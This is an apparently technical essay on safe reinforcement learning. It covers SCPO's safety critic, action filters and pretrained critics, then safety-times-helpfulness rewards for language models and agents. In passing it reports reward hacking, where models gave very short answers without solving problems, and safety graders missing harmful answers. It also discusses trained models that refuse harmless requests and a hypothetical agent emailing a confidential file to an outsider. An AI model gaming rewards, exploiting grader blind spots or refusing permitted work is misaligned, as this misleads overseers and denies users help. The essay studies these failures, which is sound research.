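If the policy never changed, more data would bring the critic's estimates closer to the correct values. In SCPO, the policy changes while the critic learns, so the correct values change too, because $q$ is the probability that the current policy stays safe. The policy also determines where the agent goes, and so what data the critic learns from. The critic's estimates in turn affect the policy through its rewards.

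This loop can help the agent, because as the policy becomes safer, the estimates rise and its rewards count for more. But the loop can also keep an estimate low. A route with a low estimate yields little reward, so the agent takes it less often and collects little evidence that could raise the estimate.

The estimates also lag behind the policy, because SCPO weights each round's rewards before it updates the critic. They tend to be too low while the policy is getting safer and too high while it is getting more dangerous.

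### Starting with every state rated unsafe

Mhamed and Gu make the critic pessimistic at the start by clipping its output to between 0 and 1. An untrained network's output is close to 0, so nearly every weighted reward is too. A critic with a sigmoid output would typically start near 0.5, which gives a weight of about 0.06 at $k = 4$.

The policy can't learn much from rewards this small. Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, but this magnifies the ordinary critic's errors along with the differences in reward.

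How long the pessimism lasts depends on how the critic learns. SCPO calculates the critic's training targets from whole recorded runs, and every step of a safe run gets a target of 1. One round on the ball tasks contains about 131 runs, and the critic makes 2,560 small updates on them. If the policy is often safe, a few rounds should raise the estimates.

With single-step targets, the pessimism would last longer. The target for a safe state would be $(1-\gamma) + \gamma\,\hat q(s')$, which is 0.005 if the estimates start at 0 and $\gamma = 0.995$. Far from the end of a run, 100 exact passes over entirely safe data would raise the estimate to 0.39, and 250 would raise it to 0.71. At $k = 4$, the corresponding weights would be 0.02 and 0.26.

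If the untrained policy is almost always unsafe, as in CartSafe, the low estimates are correct and more data won't raise them. If 1 run in 1,000 is safe, a round of 131 runs has only a 12% chance of containing a safe one. Discounting makes the estimate slightly higher for runs that stay within budget longer. The training target at the start of a run is 0.049 if the run goes over budget at step 10, and 0.095 if it goes over at step 20. But at $k = 5$, the exponent used for CartSafe, the weights are only about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $8 \times 10^{-6}$. Multiplying the reward by such small weights doesn't give the agent a usable direction, so SCPO has to rely on its cost term.

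### An optimistic start

A critic that starts near 1 leaves the rewards almost unchanged, so at first the agent learns as quickly as with ordinary PPO and does as little to avoid violations. If half of the untrained policy's runs are unsafe, the first round contains about 65 violations, which train the critic but don't reduce the rewards in that round. Optimistic errors tend to correct themselves, because the agent keeps choosing the overrated actions until their consequences show up in the data, but it commits violations in the meantime.

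Mhamed and Gu expect a pessimistic start to make the policies safer throughout training. But because SCPO doesn't filter actions, pessimism can't prevent the violations in the first round and only changes what the policy learns from that round.

A filter can be cautious from the first action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues let an action through if its estimated risk is at most

$$(1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \text{failure rate in the previous round}),$$

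where $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability. They set the initial failure rate equal to $\chi$, so the threshold starts at 0 and the agent usually has to take the least risky action it has drawn. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\chi = 0.03$, a failure rate of 1% raises the threshold to 0.0002, and a rate above 3% makes it negative. The filter therefore tightens after a bad round.

### When exploration makes a route look dangerous

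Suppose a robot can reach its goal along a ledge that is 20 steps long. If it moves steadily, it never falls. During training, however, its policy varies its movements at random to find out which work best, and this causes a 5% chance per step of a slip that ends the run. At the start of the ledge,

$$q = 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36, \qquad q^4 \approx 0.0165.$$

The critic's estimate is correct for the current policy, which falls in 64% of its crossings. But the weighting treats a risk caused by the robot's exploration as a property of the ledge.

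In this example, each step on the ledge earns a reward of 1, and a safe detour earns 8 in total. The table shows the undiscounted value of the ledge route.

| Chance of a slip per step | No weighting | $k = 1$ | $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.8 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 16.6 | 13.4 | 7.5 |
| 1% | 18.2 | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without weighting, the robot prefers the ledge from the start and can become steadier with practice. At $k = 4$, it prefers the detour until the chance of a slip drops below about 1.9%. The chance may still drop that far, because the robot loses its remaining rewards if it falls, so it learns to step more carefully whenever it crosses. But it also learns to cross less often. If it gives up the ledge before it has become steady, it stops practising, and the safety probability stays low. It then earns 8 on the detour, even though it could have learned to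 cross the ledge safely and earn 20.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested a similar choice with a filter. Their simulated agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way around, and random noise disturbed its movements. The agent crossed the bridge when the filter allowed a 20% risk and went around when it allowed only 5%. The caution was justified there because the noise came from the environment, so practice would not have removed it. A safety critic estimates only the total risk, so it can't separate the risk that practice would remove from the risk that would remain.

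An agent can also become so cautious that it never learns the task. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, trained agents to cross a simulated city without hitting pedestrians or entering a military zone. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, discounted by the length of the trip. One of their comparison methods used a Lagrange multiplier, and they tried several speeds for adjusting it. These are the results for a cost limit of zero on the larger of two maps, with three training runs per setting.

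| Step size of the multiplier | Average return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 206 |

The average return falls in steps of about a third, which suggests that the number of runs that learned to reach the goal fell from all three to two, then one, then none. When the penalty grew quickly, it deterred the agents before they had found the safe way across. A weighting with a high exponent could do the same on the ledge.

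A designer could start with a low exponent and raise it once the robot is steady. In the ledge example, the robot would then keep practising but fall in most of its early crossings. Zhang and Guo's looser starting budget involves a similar trade-off. Srinivasan and colleagues' agent instead takes its risks in the harmless practice task, where it looks for actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. This gives the critic the most data near the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

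### What SCPO's improvement bound covers

Mhamed and Gu prove a lower bound on the result of each policy update. If $\pi$ is the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one, it has the form

$$\bar V(\pi') \ \ge\ V(\pi) + L - \frac{2\,\alpha\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$V(\pi)$ is the old policy's weighted return, and $L$ is the improvement calculated from the old policy's data. $\alpha$ is the largest difference between the two policies' choices in any state, and $\epsilon$ is the largest product of an action's advantage and the relative change in its probability. With SCPO's discount of 0.99, the last term is $19{,}800\,\alpha\epsilon$, so the bound guarantees an improvement only for very small policy changes. In practice, SCPO relies on PPO's clipping to keep the changes small.

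Even when the bound does guarantee an improvement, it applies to the wrong quantity. The new policy's true weighted return is $V(\pi')$, but the left side of the bound is

$$\bar V(\pi') = E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t\; q_\pi(s_t,a_t)^k\Big],$$

which uses the old policy's safety probability $q_\pi$ instead of $q_{\pi'}$. The two returns can move in opposite directions. Suppose that on the last step of the ledge, the robot could hurry, which would earn 1.1 instead of 1 but raise the chance of a slip from 5% to 6%. At $k = 4$, hurrying raises $\bar V$ from 2.06 to 2.07. It lowers the true weighted return to 2.00, because the extra danger at the end reduces the safety probability on all 19 steps before it. An update can therefore satisfy the bound and still make the policy worse by SCPO's own objective.

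As in the parcel example, the old weights also leave out a benefit of being careful. If the robot lowers its chance of a slip from 5% to 4% on every step, the true weight on its first reward more than doubles, from 0.0165 to 0.038. SCPO doesn't count this gain, so the robot is more likely to settle for the detour.

The underlying proof technique requires a reward function that stays the same when the policy changes. An ordinary reward meets this requirement, as does the failure signal in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method, so their bound covers the new policy's own failure probability. SCPO's weighted reward changes with the policy because it contains $q$. Mhamed and Gu present their bound as a convergence analysis, but it covers only a single update, and they leave further analysis of convergence to future work.

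### Pretrained and online critics

Training the critic before the policy is one way to weaken the loop between them. Srinivasan and colleagues do this in their easier practice task, and their published procedure for the real task updates the policy but not the critic. Their safety proof assumes that the practice data cover every state and action the agent later meets.

Ascari and colleagues compared a pretrained critic with one that learns online, alongside the policy. Their agent chooses among four options, each a fixed routine for driving to the next intersection in one direction. The critic estimates the probability that the whole routine will be safe. The method multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by this estimate and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The agent therefore rarely chooses a dangerous option, and never one with an estimate of 0.

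On the smaller map, the car sometimes repeated its previous move instead of the intended one, so it had to keep its distance from pedestrians. The table compares the violations with those of the Lagrangian method over ten training runs per method.

| Critic | Larger map | Smaller map |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | almost no violations | 99% fewer |
| Online | 83% fewer | 80% fewer |

Both versions also learned to reach the goal by a nearly optimal route. In the tuning runs for the chosen settings, the Lagrangian method had 773 violations on the larger map and 77 on the smaller one. If the main experiment was similar, the online critic allowed roughly 130 violations on the larger map and 15 on the smaller one. The count for the pretrained critic appears to cover only policy training, so any violations during pretraining would be additional. Ascari and colleagues assume that the safety rules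 are correct and the sensors are free of noise.

Pretraining suits this critic because the correct estimates don't change as the policy learns. The routines are fixed, and each estimate covers only the time until the routine ends. Data from any policy that chooses among these routines can therefore train the critic. The drawback is that a routine can get a high rating for safely reaching an intersection where every exit is dangerous.

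SCPO's $q$ covers the rest of the run under the current policy, so a pretrained estimate goes out of date as the policy changes. A critic pretrained on a clumsy robot's runs would still rate the ledge at 0.36 after the robot had become steady. But pretraining could give SCPO a better starting point than an estimate of zero everywhere, as long as the critic keeps learning.

The effect of a pessimistic start doesn't carry over to SCPO either. If the option critic rates every option at 0.06, the rescaling cancels the common factor and the agent explores as it would without a critic, but in SCPO the same estimates would remove almost all the reward. The city task gives a reward only at the goal, where $q$ is 1, so an accurate SCPO critic would leave it unchanged at every exponent. The large reductions in violations come from changing which options the agent chooses, so they don't show that weighting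 its rewards would work as well.

### Remembering failures as they become rare

As the policy improves, failures become rare in the data, and an online critic can forget what led to them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) address this by storing safe and unsafe examples separately. They draw 80% of each training batch from the unsafe examples, however rarely the current policy fails.

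In one method, the critic estimates whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for a fixed number of further steps. Training cycles through collecting runs, updating the critic and updating the policy with PPO. The method uses the critic to make the smallest change to each action that should keep the robot safe, not to weight the rewards. It also trains the policy to propose actions that need less correction. When pushes disturbed the robot, it succeeded more often than with ordinary PPO or an earlier kind of safety filter.

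In tests with stronger pushes than in training, a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious. On uneven ground, the critic rated 18% of the unsafe runs as safe, compared with 25% for SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. Its false alarm rate was higher, at 6% compared with 1%. Ju and colleagues also report accuracies of 58% and 55%, which are too low to fit these error rates, so the comparison is uncertain.

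Keeping old failures would also help a critic that weights rewards, but such a critic needs correct probabilities, and overrepresenting failures in the training batches distorts them. Suppose 5% of the robot's recent examples are unsafe, but 80% of those in the batches are. The odds of a failure are then 76 times as high in the batches as in reality. If the critic fits the batches perfectly, it estimates a 43% risk for a state whose real risk is 1%. At $k = 4$, this lowers the weight on the reward from 0.96 to 0.10. The distortion grows as the policy gets safer, because real failures become rarer while their share of the batches stays the same. A designer can compensate for this in a filter by moving the threshold, but a weighting algorithm would have to convert the estimates back to the real proportions before multiplying, and update the conversion as the policy changes.

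## Multiplying helpfulness by a safety score in language models

OpenAI trains language models by multiplying helpfulness by a safety score, a product much like SCPO's. The model writes its answer to a request, called the prompt, one piece of text at a time, so each piece is an action and the whole answer is a trajectory. A grader, usually another language model, scores the finished answer, and that score is the reward.

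### Safe-completion training

OpenAI trained its earlier models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it, depending on how harmful it seemed. This works for openly malicious requests but not for dual-use ones, where the same information can serve harmless or harmful ends. OpenAI's web page *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how to ignite fireworks, who may be preparing a holiday display or building explosives. The research paper behind that page, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), reports that the model o3 gave full technical details when such a question sounded like an engineering problem, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

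Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour with the reward

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The safety score $s$ measures how well the answer follows OpenAI's content policy. It is 1 for an answer that follows the policy completely, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline or minor violations. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can get a high $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, for instance by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. Both graders see only the prompt and the final answer.

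OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. An answer now counts as unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may describe in general terms how car thieves work but may not give instructions.

### One request and three answers

The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| Answer to the fireworks question | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
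| Safety standards, where to find the manufacturer's data, and an offer to draft a checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The partial answer, which resembles GPT-5's answer in the paper, gets the highest reward. The full instructions would get a higher one only if their safety score rose above 0.6. But they already get a higher reward than the bare refusal, because the grader rates the violation as less than severe and the refusal is almost useless.

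The low reward for a bare refusal can also make a risky answer attractive. Suppose the model can attempt an answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 that is fully safe 30% of the time and otherwise severely unsafe, earning zero. Its average reward is 0.18, more than the refusal's 0.10. A refusal that offers good alternatives and has a helpfulness of 0.4 would earn more than the risky answer. Rewarding indirect helpfulness therefore makes the model safer as well as more pleasant to use.

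### How the safety score differs from a safety critic

The formula looks like SCPO's with an exponent of 1, but $q$ and $s$ measure different things. SCPO's $q$ is a forecast, made partway through a run, of whether the agent will stay safe under its current policy, whereas $s$ is a grade for a completed answer. Multiplying by $s$ is closer to the rule from which SCPO's identity starts, which removes all the reward from an unsafe run once it has ended, but safe-completion training removes only part of the reward when the violation is minor.

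This removes several of the earlier problems. The correct value of $s$ doesn't change as the model learns, because it doesn't depend on what the model would do next. The algorithm multiplies the two scores for each answer before any averaging, so it avoids the error that can arise when multiplying two averages, as Bührer and colleagues do. Since $h$ is never negative, multiplying it by a low safety score can't raise an unsafe answer's reward.

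Unlike a safety probability, the score also reflects how severe a violation is. An $s$ of 0.5 means that the answer contains a borderline or minor violation, not that it has a 50% chance of containing a violation.

As with SCPO's weighting, the model would learn nothing if every answer it tried were severely unsafe, but the initial training on examples should make this rare.

### Comparisons with refusal training

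Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair was two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3, which OpenAI had trained with refusals, and GPT-5 Thinking. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this second comparison is less controlled because the two models differ in many other ways.

Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, and automated graders scored the answers. More than half of the prompts concerned illegal activity. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

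The graders rated the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training raised this rating slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The large gain comes partly from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets 1 point and a refusal with safety advice gets 2.

Human reviewers also compared the answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

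| | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was about equal, and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point.

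Yuan and colleagues report that, in the controlled pair, safe-completion training made the model slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity. They argue that the additional failures are probably minor, and note that their classifier sometimes labels a dual-use prompt as malicious.

The results support safe-completion training as a whole but provide little evidence about the effect of multiplying the two scores. The two models in the controlled comparison differed in both their training examples and their reward, and neither comparison included a model trained on the sum of the same scores.

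### Adding the scores instead

OpenAI's earlier method did use a sum. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start with a score for helpfulness, $r_{\text{help}}$, and add terms for individual rules:

$$r = r_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

Each $\phi_i$ is usually a grader's estimate of the probability that a statement about the answer is true, such as "the answer refuses the request" or "the answer criticizes the user." The algorithm fits the weights $w_i$ to artificial examples so that better answers get higher totals. People who knew the policy well then evaluated models trained in three ways.

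| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

A sum can therefore balance safety and helpfulness well, but only with suitable weights. If the reward is $h + w s$ and the grader gives the full fireworks instructions a safety score of 0, the instructions get a reward of 1 and the partial answer gets $0.6 + w$. The model then learns to give the instructions if $w$ is below 0.4. With a product, the instructions get a reward of 0 however helpful they are.

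A large weight prevents this but can make the model refuse too often. Suppose $w$ is 3 and the grader rejects the partial answer 20% of the time. The answer then averages $0.6 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.0$, less than the 3.1 for a bare refusal. With the product, the partial answer still scores higher, 0.48 to 0.10. A rejection lowers the sum by 3, however little help was at stake, but lowers the product only by the answer's helpfulness. The same property made the gamble attractive earlier.

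*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains image-and-text models to ask clarifying questions, using a summed reward that adds points for safety and subtracts points for needless refusals. When the two weights were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely, so the final version gives safety a much larger weight.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) follows the style of Rule Based Rewards. On sensitive prompts, it gives 0.5 for safety and 1.0 for complying. Adding the two gives an unsafe answer that complies twice the reward of a safe refusal. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), which rewards correctness and brevity rather than safety, models learned to give very short answers without solving the problem. Reducing the weight on brevity delayed this but didn't reliably prevent it.

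Other methods use a minimum or a threshold, rather than a product alone, to keep a good score from making up for a bad one. On benign prompts, *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the lowest of several scores, including safety and usefulness, so a safe but useless refusal earns little. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), which trains an agent to adjust a dialogue model's prompts, multiplies weighted scores for quality and safety, but sets the reward to 0 if safety falls below a threshold. In the fireworks example, a threshold of 0.5 would give the full instructions a lower reward than the bare refusal. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) also uses a safety threshold of 0.6 when training models that handle images and text.

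### When the grader is wrong

If the grader wrongly gives the full fireworks instructions a safety score of 1, they keep their full reward and earn more than the partial answer. If it rates a harmless answer as unsafe, that answer earns 0, and the model learns to refuse a request it should have answered. Harmless programming questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which comes from a public test, can cause this second mistake.

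A robot's safety critic can learn from accidents, but a language model's harmful answers cause none during training. The grader's score is the only sign of a violation, so a grading mistake persists until a person or a better grader checks the answer.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, measured how often this happens with Jev, a commercial grader that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. Of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently rated 30 (11.2%) as safe. It made no confident false alarms. Two openly available graders, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, confidently missed 10.9% and 12.4%. Each also missed about half of the 30 answers Jev missed, so adding a second grader would help less than if their errors were independent.

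Lee and colleagues then used Jev's estimates to train language models. On harmful requests, the reward was the estimated probability that the answer was harmless. According to a separate grader, harmful answers that Jev confidently rated harmless became rarer in all 11 runs, but mostly more slowly than the harmful answers Jev could detect. The missed answers therefore made up a growing share of the remaining harm. When Lee and colleagues rounded the reward to 0 or 1, the missed answers became more common in both runs. These experiments didn't multiply the reward by helpfulness. Doing so could make the problem worse, because the most helpful of the missed answers would get the highest rewards.

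*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) uses the product of safety and helpfulness to test models instead of training them. The benchmark contains 115 tasks, each in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. Twenty models averaged 0.42, and the best, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56, but the malicious versions often leave little room for a helpful answer, which can lower the scores. On dual-use prompts, leaving out details didn't ensure that an answer was safe. The grader judged 58% of high-level answers unsafe, compared with 19% of answers that turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help.

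The grader was too lenient on dual-use prompts. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, its ratings for these prompts averaged 0.71 points below those of human raters, compared with 0.08 points below for benign and malicious prompts. The check covered 120 prompts and one model's answers. In training, the same bias would inflate $s$ for dual-use requests, which safe-completion training is meant to handle.

False alarms are a greater concern with weak graders. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes, whose accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. The trained models were about equally safe, but larger graders led to fewer needless refusals. Faulty training data can also cause needless refusals. In an early attempt with human ratings, the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The resulting model refused every harmless request in the test,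 so Mu and colleagues corrected the data before making the comparison in the table.

### Agents that act over many steps

A grader of single answers is less useful for an agent that can search the web, run programs or send email. Suppose an agent opens a confidential file, summarizes it and emails the summary to an outsider. The first two steps may be harmless on their own, so a grader that scores each step separately gives them both a 1. If the current policy often went on to send such emails, a safety critic would lower its estimate as soon as the agent opened the file.

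*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of safe completions to agents that search for information before they answer. Such agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same language models without search, and up to three times as often after training for usefulness alone. Zhan and colleagues aim to maximize safety times helpfulness, but their reward gives unsafe answers a negative score instead of 0. They found that rewarding only the final answer wasn't enough, so they also reward each safe search query and penalize each unsafe one. The bonus for safe queries could encourage needless searches, but it shrinks for later queries and stops after a fixed number. On the larger of their two models, training reduced harmful answers by more than 90% and kept question-answering performance close to that of an agent trained only to be useful.

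Other methods grade the whole trajectory. *RUBAS* (2026) scores an agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, the safety of its responses and its helpfulness. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also rewards complete trajectories and compares several attempts at the same task instead of training a critic. These grades can reflect how steps combine, but they are available only after the agent has finished.

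Two other papers do forecast violations. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent's situation by the data it has accessed, the capabilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It calculates the probability of eventually reaching a violation, $1-q$, from the probabilities of moving between these situations. In its experiments, every unsupervised agent eventually reached a violation. An accurate $q$ with no time limit would then be 0 from the start, and multiplying by it would reduce every reward to 0.

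A forecast over a limited period avoids this. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) estimates the probability that a conversation will stay safe for a given number of further turns, and its method anticipated 88.3% of violations. Both papers use their forecasts to warn of trouble, not to weight rewards. In training, either forecast would need constant updating, as SCPO's $q$ does.
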